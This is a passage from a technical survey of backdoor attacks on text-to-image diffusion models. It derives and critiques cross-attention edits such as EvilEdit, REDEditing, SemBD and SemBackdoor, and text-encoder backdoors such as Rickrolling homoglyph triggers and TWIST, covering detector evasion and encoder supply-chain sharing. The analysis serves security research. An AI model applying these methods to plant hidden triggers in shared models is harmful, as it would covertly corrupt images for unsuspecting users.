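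$$W' = \Big(\lambda W + \sum_i Wc_i^*c_i^{T}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_ic_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

The same formula gives the new key matrix. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and the software can treat each one separately. The whole edit took about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits. For each one they wrote five related prompts that should change and five neighbouring prompts that should not. After the edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, "a puppy" should come out green and "a cat" should not. They used CLIP to classify the images. After editing, 88% of images from the source prompts and 69% from the related prompts showed the intended change, compared with about 10% and 12% before. On the neighbouring prompts, the share of images that still matched the original description fell from 90% to 68%. FID, the measure that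 backdoor papers most often cite as proof of harmlessness, improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10. An edit can therefore spoil about one in five images of closely related things without worsening FID.

For a backdoor, part of what TIME does well is a fault. A person who recolours dogs wants puppies to follow, whereas an attacker who redirects "beautiful cat" wants "cat" to stay behind. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, supplied the missing piece, again for benign reasons. They noticed that TIME's penalty holds back all directions equally, so an edit that makes doctors female may also make teachers female. Their method, UCE, replaces the penalty with a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, alongside the list $E$ of concepts to edit:

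$$\min_{W'}\; \sum_{c_i\in E}\lVert W'c_i - Wc_i^*\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{c_j\in P}\lVert W'c_j - Wc_j\rVert_2^2$$

This too has a closed-form solution. If $P$ consists of suitably scaled coordinate axes, the second sum becomes TIME's penalty, so TIME is a special case. The destination determines what an edit does. Sending an artist's name to "art" erases the artist's style, and sending a sensitive word to the empty prompt weakens its effect. When a concept has several tokens, UCE aligns only the last one.

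The preserve list helps. Gandikota and colleagues tried to even out the genders in pictures of 35 professions and measured the remaining imbalance, where zero means an even split. The unedited model scored 0.67, TIME 0.44, and TIME with a preserve list 0.31. Full UCE, which also tunes the strength of each edit, scored 0.22. However, one set of matrices can hold only a limited number of edits. Erasing 100 artists raised FID only from 14.49 to 15.09, but erasing 500 raised it to 72.40, even with the other 500 artists in the collection on the preserve list.

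### EvilEdit

The attack that Wang and colleagues presented at ACM Multimedia in 2024 puts a trigger where TIME has its source prompt and a target where TIME has its destination. With $c_{tr}$ and $c_{ta}$ for the embeddings of the two, the objective and its solution are

$$\min_{W^*}\;\lVert W^*c_{tr} - Wc_{ta}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert_F^2$$

$$W^* = \big(Wc_{ta}c_{tr}^{T} + \lambda W\big)\big(c_{tr}c_{tr}^{T}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

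EvilEdit applies this to every key and value matrix in the denoiser, without images or training. Wang and colleagues report that it takes one second and always succeeds, but other teams have measured lower success rates.

TIME adds an attribute to an object and pairs the words that its two prompts share, but "beautiful cat" and "zebra" share none. EvilEdit therefore drops the word-by-word pairing and aligns the trigger's embedding directly with the target's. *ReFACT* (2023), a method for editing the text encoder, had the same problem in its comparison with TIME on edits such as turning an apple into an avocado. It edited only the padding tokens that fill a prompt up to its fixed length, because no other tokens matched.

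When the trigger is a phrase, EvilEdit also protects the words in it. The tokenizer splits "beautiful cat" into "beautiful" and "cat", and both go on a list that Wang and colleagues call the protected whitelist. With $p_1,\dots,p_n$ for their embeddings, the objective becomes

$$\min_{W^*}\;\lVert W^*c_{tr} - Wc_{ta}\rVert_2^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert W^*p_i - Wp_i\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W^*-W\rVert_F^2$$

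This is UCE's preserve list with TIME's penalty added. Besides limiting the damage, the penalty ensures that the matrix in the formula has an inverse. Without $\lambda$ it would not, because a list of two or three protected words leaves most directions in the embedding space unconstrained. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a paper on erasing concepts, gives the same reason for the third term in its version of the UCE loss.

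The list covers only the trigger's own words. Only $\lambda$ protects "kitten", "dog" and "beautiful dog", and the list is empty for a single-word trigger. The evidence that the list works is a set of sample pictures. Without the list, the prompts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a beautiful flower" could set off the backdoor, and with it they gave a cat and a flower. Wang and colleagues didn't count how often either happened.

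A variant called EvilEditVTA takes a picture as its target, for content that is hard to describe in words. It uses a form of Textual Inversion, which takes a few minutes, to find a text embedding that reproduces the picture, then puts this embedding into the same formula as before. In the published test the picture showed a zebra, and the classifier checked only whether the output showed a zebra. The reported success therefore doesn't measure how closely the output resembles the chosen picture, although that resemblance is the reason for using a picture as the target.

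### Why other words move too

The formula looks as if it rewrites the whole matrix, but the change has a very simple form. Adding and subtracting $Wc_{tr}c_{tr}^{T}$ in the first bracket of EvilEdit's solution gives

$$Wc_{ta}c_{tr}^{T}+\lambda W = W\big(c_{tr}c_{tr}^{T}+\lambda I\big) + W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})c_{tr}^{T}$$

Multiplying by the inverse turns the first part back into $W$. For the second part, note that

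$$c_{tr}^{T}\big(c_{tr}c_{tr}^{T}+\lambda I\big) = \big(\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2+\lambda\big)c_{tr}^{T}$$

so multiplying $c_{tr}^{T}$ by the inverse only divides it by a number. The edited matrix is

$$W^* = W + \frac{W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\,c_{tr}^{T}}{\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

The change is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. It is in effect a rank-one LoRA adapter that requires no training. The derivation treats each phrase as a single vector. If an attacker aligns several token vectors at once, the rank can rise to the number of tokens aligned.

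Applying $W^*$ to the embedding $c$ of any other word shows what happens to that word:

$$W^*c - Wc = \frac{c_{tr}\cdot c}{\lVert c_{tr}\rVert^2+\lambda}\;W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})$$

The edit moves words along the line from the trigger to the target, by an amount that depends on each word's dot product with the trigger. A word that closely resembles the trigger moves most of the distance that the trigger does, while words at right angles to it don't move.

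For a two-dimensional example, let $W$ be the identity matrix, the trigger $(2,0)$, the target $(0,2)$ and $\lambda=1$. The trigger's squared length is 4, so it moves 4/5, or 80%, of the way to the target and lands on $(0.4, 1.6)$. A neighbouring word at $(1,1)$ has a dot product of 2 with the trigger, so it moves by 2/5 of the difference between target and trigger, $(-2,2)$, a shift of $(-0.8,+0.8)$.

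Protecting the neighbour, with $p=(1,1)$, changes the row vector in the formula:

$$W^*-W = W(c_{ta}-c_{tr})\;c_{tr}^{T}\big(c_{tr}c_{tr}^{T}+pp^{T}+\lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

The matrix in the bracket is now $\begin{pmatrix}6&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$, and the row vector is $(4/11,\,-2/11)$. The neighbour's shift falls to about $(-0.36,+0.36)$, less than half its previous size, but the trigger moves only 8/11 (about 73%) of the way.

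| Embedding | Output before the edit | After the plain edit | After the edit with (1,1) protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger (2,0) | (2,0) | (0.40, 1.60) | (0.55, 1.45) |
| Neighbour (1,1) | (1,1) | (0.20, 1.80) | (0.64, 1.36) |
| Unrelated word (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,1) | (0.36, 0.64) |

In the last row, the word $(0,1)$ is at right angles to the trigger, so the plain edit leaves it alone, but the protected edit moves it in the opposite direction from the others. To limit how far $(1,1)$ moves, the row vector needs a negative component, which also moves any word that resembles the protected word but not the trigger. Real embeddings have far more dimensions than this example. *ACE* (2025), another paper on concept editing, gives 768 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,024 for version 2.1. The effect on any one word is therefore probably smaller, though nobody seems to have measured it.

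The derivation also shows that, in the plain edit, a larger $\lambda$ shrinks the shifts of the trigger and its neighbours by the same factor. This weakens the edit without making it more selective, and only protected words change the ratio between the two shifts. Weakening the edit may still help, because a word that has moved 30% of the way to "zebra" may still produce a recognisable cat. Wang and colleagues did find that very small values of $\lambda$ ruin the model.

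In real models, a $\lambda$ of 1 probably restrains the trigger much less than in the example. When Orgad and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1,000 in a small validation test, the share of related prompts that followed an edit fell only from 60% to 47%, and it took a $\lambda$ of 100,000 to reduce it to 22%. This slow decline suggests that the squared lengths of real embeddings are at least in the hundreds, so EvilEdit's default setting should move the trigger nearly all the way to the target.

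### One embedding and many sentences

Even if the edit moves the embedding of "beautiful cat" all the way to the target, a prompt containing the phrase may not produce a zebra. The edit matches the vectors that the encoder produces for the phrase as the attacker entered it. In "a beautiful cat sits on a bench under a tree", the encoder also processes other words, so its vector for "cat" is different. By the formula above, this vector moves in proportion to its dot product with the original. If it had the same length as the original and a cosine of 0.7 with it, it would move 70% as far, from a different starting point.

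The tokens after "cat" also affect the result, because the vectors for "sits", "bench" and the padding at the end all contain some information about the cat. The more one of these vectors resembles the trigger, the further the edit moves it. The denoiser then averages over some values that now describe a zebra and others that still describe a scene with a cat.

This is a problem for the attacker because the formula doesn't distinguish between a trigger in a new sentence and a nearby phrase without the trigger. In the worked example, the point $(1,1)$ could stand for either "beautiful cat" in an unfamiliar sentence or plain "cat". The attacker wants the former to move and the latter to stay, but no matrix can do both if they have the same embedding.

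Orgad and colleagues measured this trade-off by comparing edits that used a prompt alone with edits that also used three extra phrasings of it, such as "a photo of" and "an image of" followed by the prompt. With the extra phrasings, the share of related prompts that changed rose from 60.2% to 67.8%, and the share of neighbouring prompts that stayed intact fell from 67.8% to 65.4%. The comparison covered only eight edits, but both changes are in the expected direction.

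Wang and colleagues claim that EvilEdit works wherever the trigger appears in a prompt, so it needs no training on varied contexts. Several of their sample images show the target being produced from long prompts. They also edited the single word "cat", put it into 80 prompt templates and plotted the resulting values in the first cross-attention layer. The values had moved into the target's region. But they measured the success rate only on one short template, "a photo of a" followed by the trigger, and don't report how often longer prompts produce the target.

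### REDEditing moves related attributes together

In *REDEditing*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2025) object that EvilEdit relies on the assumption that the model stores each concept in isolation. With "cat" as the trigger and "zebra" as the target, "a man feeds a cat" should produce a believable image of a man feeding a zebra. EvilEdit changes the animal but leaves the rest of the scene suited to a cat, and the example images contain implausible areas. They blame the same assumption for damage to ordinary images.

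Their method moves the trigger's associations along with the trigger. A language model, DeepSeek, lists corresponding attributes of the two concepts, such as cats eating fish and zebras eating grass. The method uses CLIP's text encoder to judge which attributes are relevant and keeps up to 20 pairs. It then solves one least-squares problem that maps every cat phrase to its zebra counterpart. A second term preserves the target concept, replacing the long lists of unrelated concepts that other editing methods need. The method is in effect UCE with an edit list written by a language model. Using many phrases should also ease the problem of context, since 20 phrases about cats cover more of the embedding space than one does.

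The method also uses a scaling factor to balance the two terms of the solution, because one can outweigh the other when phrases differ in their number of tokens. Another addition, the knowledge isolation constraint, makes a small correction to the weights that is meant to push the trigger's new output as far as possible from its old one.

Guo and colleagues ran their main test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 1,000 images generated from 100 varied prompts containing "cat". They started from EvilEdit and added their changes one at a time. The clean model had an FID of 19.47.

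| Version | Attack success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 82.0% | 45.48 |
| With related attributes | 86.6% | 33.29 |
| With the scaling factor as well | 88.1% | 30.77 |
| With the isolation step as well | 91.3% | 25.34 |

Each change improves both measures, and the related attributes contribute most. The claimed 11% gain in success rate is relative; the absolute gain is 9.3 percentage points. The paper also states that the backdoored model's FID is within 1.3% of the clean model's, but the reported figures, 25.34 and 19.47, differ by 30%.

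It is harder to tell whether REDEditing fixes the problem that motivated it, because the study doesn't measure whether a scene makes sense. The closest measure is the CLIP score between a triggered image and a description that openly names the target, which rose from 23.02 with EvilEdit to 29.62 with REDEditing. The images evidently fit the full description better, but a clearer zebra would raise the score even if the scene made no more sense. The evidence for more natural scenes is a set of example pictures.

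Readers should also be cautious about the FID figures, because editing only the first cross-attention layer gave an FID of 136.75, far worse than editing all the layers, although it changes far fewer weights. Guo and colleagues explain that the unedited layers mix the old meaning with the new one. That could account for strange images when the trigger is present, but the FID is supposed to come from prompts without the trigger. The trigger is also the single word "cat", so the tests don't cover the harder task of redirecting a phrase without changing the meanings of its individual words.

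### SemBD makes a meaning the trigger

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, argue that fixed triggers and single-object targets make backdoors easier to detect. A defender can search for a fixed word or phrase by trying out candidates. A single target object produces similar cross-attention patterns across triggered images, and some detectors look for this similarity. Their method, SemBD, which they presented at ICML 2026, uses a described event as the trigger, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard, however the prompt words it. The target is a scene with several things in it, such as an astronaut riding a horse on Mars.

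SemBD starts from 11 sentences that describe the same event, among them "In the yard, the cat ran after a butterfly". A frozen copy of the clean model computes the keys and values of the target scene, and training adjusts the key and value matrices of a second copy until the 11 sentences yield the same ones. This kind of training, in which one model learns to reproduce the internal outputs of another, is called distillation. To keep parts of the event from setting off the backdoor, the method also takes fragments of the trigger sentences and ties their keys and values to those of the clean model. Leaving out the separate weights for keys and values, the loss is

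$$L = \sum_{i}\lVert W^*c_{tr}^{(i)} - Wc_{ta}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{reg}\sum_{j}\lVert W^*c_{reg}^{(j)} - Wc_{reg}^{(j)}\rVert_2^2$$

where $c_{tr}^{(i)}$ is a trigger sentence and $c_{reg}^{(j)}$ a fragment. This is EvilEdit's objective with many versions of the trigger and a much longer list of protected phrases, and without the penalty on the overall change. It is still quadratic, so a formula could in principle minimise it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues take 800 steps of gradient descent instead, each with one trigger sentence and one fragment. Like EvilEdit, the method needs no images, because it compares keys and values and never runs the denoiser during training.

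The trigger generalises to new sentences with the same meaning. GPT-5, a language model, wrote 100 such sentences, and every image that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from them showed the target. Across five pairs of trigger and target, the average success rate was 99.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 99.6% on the larger SDXL. With only a few trigger sentences in training, success was low or unstable. This fits the argument about context, since a few embeddings cover too little of the region where sentences with the same meaning lie.

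A region needs a boundary, and the evidence on that is more mixed. Without the fragments in the loss, 77.8% of images from incomplete versions of the event showed the target on Stable Diffusion 1.5. With them, the figure was 3.0%. A broader test used rewritten prompts, each with one element of the event missing:

| Prompt | False triggers, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | False triggers, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
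| Subject missing | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action missing | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object missing | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene missing | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Similar event, such as a dog chasing the butterfly | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On SDXL, a prompt about a butterfly in a yard, with no cat, produced the target more than a third of the time. The embeddings suggest this happened because prompts without the subject were hard to separate from complete trigger prompts. Their average similarity to the trigger on SDXL was 0.91, against 0.94 for complete trigger prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 the figures were 0.66 and 0.81. Ordinary images also changed more than under EvilEdit, with an LPIPS of 0.33 against 0.19 in the same study, although FID was no worse than the clean model's.

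SemBD was designed to be harder to detect, and three published detectors, one of them in two versions, flagged between 2% and 26% of its triggered prompts, compared with between 11% and 37% for EvilEdit. Part of the improvement comes from the choice of target rather than the meaning-based trigger. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues gave SemBD a single object as its target, both versions of the detector that examines cross-attention caught nearly every triggered prompt. The tests also don't include a defender who searches through descriptions of events instead of words. A whole event is a poor trigger for an attacker who relies on victims to type it unprompted, because few people will happen to ask for a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard.

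### AttnBackdoor and SemBackdoor

In *Key-Value Mapping-Based Text-to-Image Diffusion Model Backdoor Attacks*, Chai, Hou and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier attacks for changing too many weights and controlling the target too loosely. They propose AttnBackdoor, which changes the same matrices as EvilEdit, and SemBackdoor, which changes one matrix in the text encoder.

AttnBackdoor returns to training on pictures, pairing three to six photographs of the target with captions such as "a photo of [V] apple". It uses the usual diffusion loss but updates only the key and value matrices, so it amounts to the DreamBooth attack confined to the part of the denoiser that reads the text. This training also attaches the target to the word "apple", and 85.3% of images from prompts without the full trigger showed the target. Chai and colleagues then mixed in an equal number of ordinary apple pictures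 with plain captions, much as DreamBooth does to prevent language drift. This cut false triggers to 11.2% and lowered the success rate only from 94.2% to 91.0%. Even at that rate of false triggers, people generating ordinary pictures of apples would soon notice the backdoor.

With a teddy bear as the target, AttnBackdoor succeeded in 97.2% of images, against 79.0% for the Textual Inversion attack and 63.2% for the DreamBooth attack. But it had the worst FID of the six methods compared, at 38.48. Chai and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for reproducing one particular object faithfully, though they did not measure faithfulness and offer only example pictures as evidence of it.

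SemBackdoor edits the second matrix of a feed-forward block, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. Let $k$ be the vector that enters this matrix $W$ at the last token of the trigger, and $v$ the output that the attacker wants. The new matrix is

$$W^* = W + \frac{(v-Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{T}}{k^{T}C^{-1}k}$$

This is again a rank-one change, but unlike EvilEdit it uses a matrix $C$ that records how the encoder's internal vectors vary over 100,000 samples of ordinary text. The trigger now moves all the way to $v$, and another vector $k'$ moves in proportion to $k^{T}C^{-1}k'$ instead of the plain dot product. $C^{-1}$ gives little weight to directions in which ordinary text varies a lot. Words that resemble the trigger only in those directions should therefore move less, without any list of protected words.

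The measurements are consistent with SemBackdoor being less disruptive than AttnBackdoor. Its LPIPS was 0.11, compared with 0.25 for AttnBackdoor, and it succeeded in 98.6% of images for the teddy bear. Editing the encoder's early layers gave success rates of about 98%, and editing the last three gave about 89%. Both methods did best with the trigger "[v]cat", at 96.2% for SemBackdoor and 93.0% for AttnBackdoor. With the everyday phrase "beautiful cat" they reached 89.5% and 83.1%. Artificial triggers were not always better, since SemBackdoor's success rate was only 84.5% with the nonsense word "cfzxc". Chai and colleagues measured false triggers only for AttnBackdoor, so how often a word such as "cat" sets off SemBackdoor remains untested. The results are also slightly inconsistent. The main comparison lists the 98.6% next to the parameter count of a rank-one edit, but a later test gives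 97.8% for rank one and 98.6% for rank five.

The tests support the criticism of the personalisation attacks and BadT2I, which all changed more weights than SemBackdoor and succeeded less often. They don't show an advance over direct editing, because they didn't include EvilEdit. The omission is especially serious for AttnBackdoor, which changes the same matrices as EvilEdit but needs photographs and training to do so.

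How well these edits carry over to newer models depends on the architecture. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works in any model with linear cross-attention projections, and the same must be true of EvilEdit, which uses the same kind of solution. REDEditing and SemBD worked on SDXL, which has such layers. Chai and colleagues point out that DiT, a transformer design for the denoiser, instead brings in the prompt through self-attention and normalisation layers, so an attacker would have to find other matrices to edit. All the experiments on these five attacks used versions of Stable Diffusion with a U-Net.

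## Changing the text encoder

Most of these edits depend on how the denoiser is built, but the text encoder runs before the denoiser. If an altered encoder maps "dog" to the vectors that a clean encoder produces for "cat", an unmodified denoiser draws a cat, whether it is a U-Net or a transformer.

### Why attackers choose the encoder

Text encoders are shared as separate files. *TWIST* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three most popular text encoders on Civitai, a website for sharing image models and add-ons, had about 115,000, 64,000 and 18,000 downloads.

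Struppek and colleagues add that people normally use a downloaded encoder unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to make the backdoor survive further training. A backdoored encoder can also affect programs that don't generate images. Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into a search tool for LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images, and entered the same query 32 times with a different trigger character each time. For each trigger, the tool returned images close to that backdoor's target.

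Changing the text encoder also takes less compute than changing the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder, CLIP-L, has 123 million weights, while the denoiser has 860 million. The attacker can train the encoder on text alone, because the goal is to make its vectors for one text match those for another.

This attack is limited because an altered encoder controls only the description given to the denoiser. Jiang and colleagues point out that the attack can't force the model to produce one particular picture. Struppek and colleagues note that it also fails if the denoiser can't generate the target.

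### Rickrolling the Artist

Struppek and colleagues presented their attack at ICCV 2023, a computer vision conference. Their paper's title refers to an internet prank in which a link unexpectedly leads to a Rick Astley music video. In their example, changing one letter in a prompt about a boat on a lake makes Stable Diffusion draw Astley.

The method starts with two copies of the clean encoder. The teacher, $E$, stays fixed, while training changes the student, $\tilde E$. When a caption $v$ contains the trigger $t$, the student should produce the embedding that the teacher gives the target prompt $y_t$:

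$$L_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{v\in X} d\big(E(y_t),\,\tilde E(v\oplus t)\big)$$

For an ordinary caption $w$, the student should produce the same embedding as the teacher:

$$L_{\text{utility}} = \frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'} d\big(E(w),\,\tilde E(w)\big)$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are two batches of captions, and $d$ is the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two embeddings point in the same direction. Training minimises $L_{\text{utility}} + \beta L_{\text{backdoor}}$, where $\beta$ weights the backdoor loss. BadT2I later used the same two-part loss, but it compares the denoiser's noise predictions, so it needs images.

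The target can be a complete prompt, such as "a white teapot", which replaces everything the user asked for. It can also be an attribute, such as a black-and-white style. In that case, the teacher receives the user's caption with the attribute in place of the word that contains the trigger, and the student learns to add the attribute while keeping the rest of the scene.

Struppek and colleagues mostly used look-alike characters, or homoglyphs, as triggers. The Latin, Cyrillic and Greek alphabets each have a letter that looks like "o". Readers can't tell these letters apart, but each has its own character code in Unicode, so replacing the Latin "o" in "boat" with the Cyrillic one gives the encoder different tokens. In the tests, Greek, Korean and Armenian look-alikes worked as well as the Cyrillic letter. Sample images show that emojis and whole words can also serve as triggers.

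A look-alike letter is an easier trigger to plant than "beautiful cat". English captions almost never contain a Cyrillic letter, so the two losses rarely pull the same embedding in different directions. But a simple scan for non-Latin letters would find it.

Struppek and colleagues trained encoders with different balances between the two losses to find out what each contributes. For each altered version, the table gives averages over five encoders, each with one target prompt. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

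| Encoder | Triggered prompts: similarity to the target | Ordinary prompts: similarity to the clean encoder | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 |
| Both losses, standard balance | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 |
| Utility loss only | 0.26 | 0.99 | 17.68 |
| Both losses, backdoor loss weighted 100 times more | 0.76 | 0.40 | 140.91 |
| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 |

Without the utility loss, the backdoor works almost perfectly but the encoder is useless for anything else. With both losses, FID rises by only about 0.5. This rise may not come from the backdoor, since training with the utility loss alone raised FID slightly more. The balance between the two losses doesn't need careful tuning, because results were similar with $\beta$ from half to ten times its standard value.

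Triggered images also matched the target prompt about as well as images the clean model generated from that prompt, with CLIP scores of 30.8 and 30.3. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single data-centre GPU. One encoder could hold 32 backdoors, although the target prompts then took effect less precisely. The only attack success rates for this method come from later studies.

The attack sometimes leaves part of the original scene in the picture, especially when the trigger is in an extra keyword at the end of the prompt. Some prompts need more than one changed letter for the attack to work fully. Attribute backdoors sometimes fail to change the appearance of celebrities.

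The average scores also don't reflect some harm to ordinary prompts. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, planted a black-and-white backdoor by this method, and the model then sometimes returned colour pictures when an ordinary prompt asked for a black-and-white photo.

### TWIST edits one matrix

Rickrolling adjusts all 123 million weights of the encoder, using a large set of captions. TWIST (Li et al., ACL 2025) needs no captions and changes only one matrix in an MLP, or feed-forward block. Earlier research on language models had found that MLPs in the middle layers store facts somewhat like a lookup table, where a particular input vector retrieves a particular output. TWIST changes the output that the encoder retrieves for the trigger.

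If $W$ is the matrix and $x$ the vector that enters it, the edit and its effect are

$$W' = W + uv^{T}, \qquad W'x = Wx + (v\cdot x)\,u$$

The two vectors have different roles. The product $v\cdot x$ determines how strongly the edit acts on a given input, so $v$ works as a detector for the trigger. The vector $u$ is what the edit adds to the output. (Li and colleagues use the letters this way in their formula and swap them in their algorithm.)

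The calculation has three steps, the first of which finds $v$. The software runs the trigger, for example "dog", through the encoder in several short contexts, such as "an illustration of dog". It then averages the vectors that enter the chosen matrix and scales the average to length one.

The second step looks for a shift, $\delta$, in the matrix's output that will turn the trigger's final embedding into the target's. A clean teacher encoder $T$ supplies the embedding of the target $t$, in this case "cat". The software starts with $\delta=0$, adds it to the output of the matrix and lets the remaining layers process the result. It then adjusts $\delta$ by gradient descent to reduce

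$$L = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\lVert E_\delta(c(s)) - T(t)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda L_{\text{reg}}(\delta)$$

where $c(s)$ is the trigger $s$ in context $c$, $C$ is the set of contexts and $E_\delta$ is the encoder with the shift in place. The first term is the matching loss. Averaging it over several contexts keeps the edit from working in only one sentence, which was a weakness of the one-second formula in EvilEdit. The second term grows with the size of $\delta$ and so discourages large changes.

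The third step converts the shift into a permanent change to the weights. If $x_s$ is the vector that enters the matrix for the trigger, the software sets $u=\delta/(v\cdot x_s)$. The edited matrix then shifts the trigger's output by exactly $\delta$. For any other input, the formula gives

$$W'x - Wx = \frac{v\cdot x}{v\cdot x_s}\,\delta$$

As in EvilEdit, other words move in proportion to their resemblance to the trigger.

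The main difference from Rickrolling is that TWIST's loss doesn't compare the altered encoder with the clean one on ordinary prompts. Apart from the geometry, only the penalty limits spillover. The penalty helps. When Li and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, LPIPS fell clearly and the success rate stayed almost the same.

The method takes 25 seconds. Li and colleagues call it training-free, although it uses up to 100 rounds of gradient descent to adjust only one vector. They count 2.36 million changed parameters because every number in a 768 by 3,072 matrix can change. But the change has rank one, so the 3,840 numbers in $u$ and $v$ describe it completely.

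### Which layer, and which models

Li and colleagues tested the edit in layers 3 to 11 of the CLIP encoder with four trigger-target pairs, such as a car that becomes a cow and a cucumber that becomes a banana. Layer 7 worked best, with an average success rate of 91%, and layers near the input or output did much worse. The researchers call layer 7 the encoder's bottleneck and argue that the later middle layers hold the most abstract features of the text.

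The best layer to edit seems to depend on the method, so this result may reflect TWIST more than CLIP. SemBackdoor, the other rank-one edit of the encoder, worked best in the early layers, and it measures the similarity between inputs differently from TWIST.

The next table shows how well TWIST turned "dog" into a cat in five image models.

| Model | Success rate | FID, clean | FID, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
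| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 23.70 | 24.84 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 23.80 | 24.44 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98% | 27.36 | 27.88 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 98% | 83.11 | 83.41 |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 29.48 | 32.75 |

The high FID for the clean Stable Diffusion XL probably reflects the test set-up, since another team measured 18.65 for the same model. The success rates are also approximate. In a more detailed test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 500 images from 50 sentence templates, the same dog-to-cat edit succeeded 93% of the time instead of 100%. The rates for three other pairs in that test were 97% (elephant to zebra), 89% (car to cow) and 85% (cake to pizza). With five backdoors in one encoder, the average was 91.6%.

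The trigger in all these object tests is a plain noun, so they don't show whether TWIST can redirect "beautiful cat" and leave "cat" alone. Li and colleagues came closer to testing this by using an asterisk after the noun as the trigger. In the sample images, the noun with the asterisk produced the target and ordinary prompts were unaffected, but Li and colleagues didn't report how often the noun alone produced the target. With the accented letter "ô" as the trigger, the success rate was 95.4%.

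Li and colleagues also re-tested three older attacks, two of which scored well below TWIST. When they combined TWIST with public LoRA adapters, some of the adapters weakened or disabled it.

### Models with several text encoders

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only one text encoder, but newer models have more. Stable Diffusion XL has two CLIP encoders, and FLUX.1 has a CLIP encoder and T5, a larger language-processing network. Stable Diffusion 3 has CLIP-L, the larger CLIP-G, and T5-XXL, which holds about 4.8 billion of the three encoders' 5.6 billion weights. If an attacker alters one of the three, the other two still pass on the original prompt.

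In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied which of Stable Diffusion 3's three text encoders an attacker has to alter. They trained a backdoor into each encoder separately, using the two losses from Rickrolling and a Cyrillic "o" as the trigger. They then assembled models with every possible combination of altered and clean encoders, seven of which have at least one altered encoder.

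Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested four kinds of target. A whole-prompt target replaced the entire scene, for example with a white teapot. An object target turned a dog into something else, such as a cat, a cup or a banana. A style target made the picture look like a pencil sketch or pixel art, and an action target changed "pointing" to an action involving physical contact, such as "holding". For each kind, they looked for the smallest set of encoders they could alter to get results as good as altering all three.

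| Target | Smallest sufficient set | Success, all three altered | Success, smallest set altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | CLIP-L, CLIP-G and T5-XXL | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Object | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% |
| Style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 100% | 99.6% |
| Action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 76% |

Replacing the whole prompt was the only task that required altering T5-XXL. With only the two CLIP encoders altered, the success rate was 70%. This is plausible because a clean T5-XXL still supplies a full description of the original scene, and the target has to override all of it. When only one object changes, the clean and altered encoders still supply matching descriptions of the rest of the picture.

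Actions were the hardest target. Altering the third encoder didn't help, and Chen, Jeong and colleagues suggest that the denoiser partly determines how two figures interact. Their CLIP scores are consistent with this. The attacked models scored about 23 for the target actions, the same as the clean model, which was apparently given prompts that named the action openly. The altered encoders may therefore convey the action about as well as naming it in the prompt does, while the denoiser often fails to draw it.

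The whole-prompt success rates may be somewhat too high, because the study counted an attack as successful whenever an image-understanding model detected the target in the picture. A white teapot in the original scene would count as a success, although the attack is supposed to remove that scene. The tests for whole prompts and styles also used only 50 captions, so differences of one or two percentage points mean little.

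### One encoder in FLUX.1, three in Stable Diffusion 3

For FLUX.1, TWIST altered only the T5 encoder and left CLIP clean. The model still drew a cat for "dog" in 95% of images, though its FID rose the most among the five models. One altered encoder can therefore override a clean one, but Li and colleagues didn't report results for altering FLUX.1's CLIP encoder alone or both encoders together, so the experiment can't show whether T5 was the necessary or best choice. They also tested only an object swap on FLUX.1, the kind of target that needed the fewest altered encoders in Stable Diffusion 3.

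Chen, Jeong and colleagues tested every combination of encoders, so their results can show which encoders are necessary, but only for one model and one way of training. A combination that fails with Rickrolling's losses might succeed with another method. They didn't run TWIST on Stable Diffusion 3 because TWIST's code wasn't public.

Both studies found that changing one encoder is enough to replace an object, but the encoder was T5 in one and CLIP-G in the other. The models' designs may explain this difference. According to Li and colleagues, CLIP gives FLUX.1 a summary of the whole prompt, while T5 supplies the detailed sequence of vectors. In Stable Diffusion 3, the CLIP encoders also supply vectors for individual tokens, so they have more influence over a particular object. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via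 Representation Steering*, altered both kinds of encoder in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, but put the hidden behaviour in the program code instead of the trained weights.

### Small adapters instead of full training

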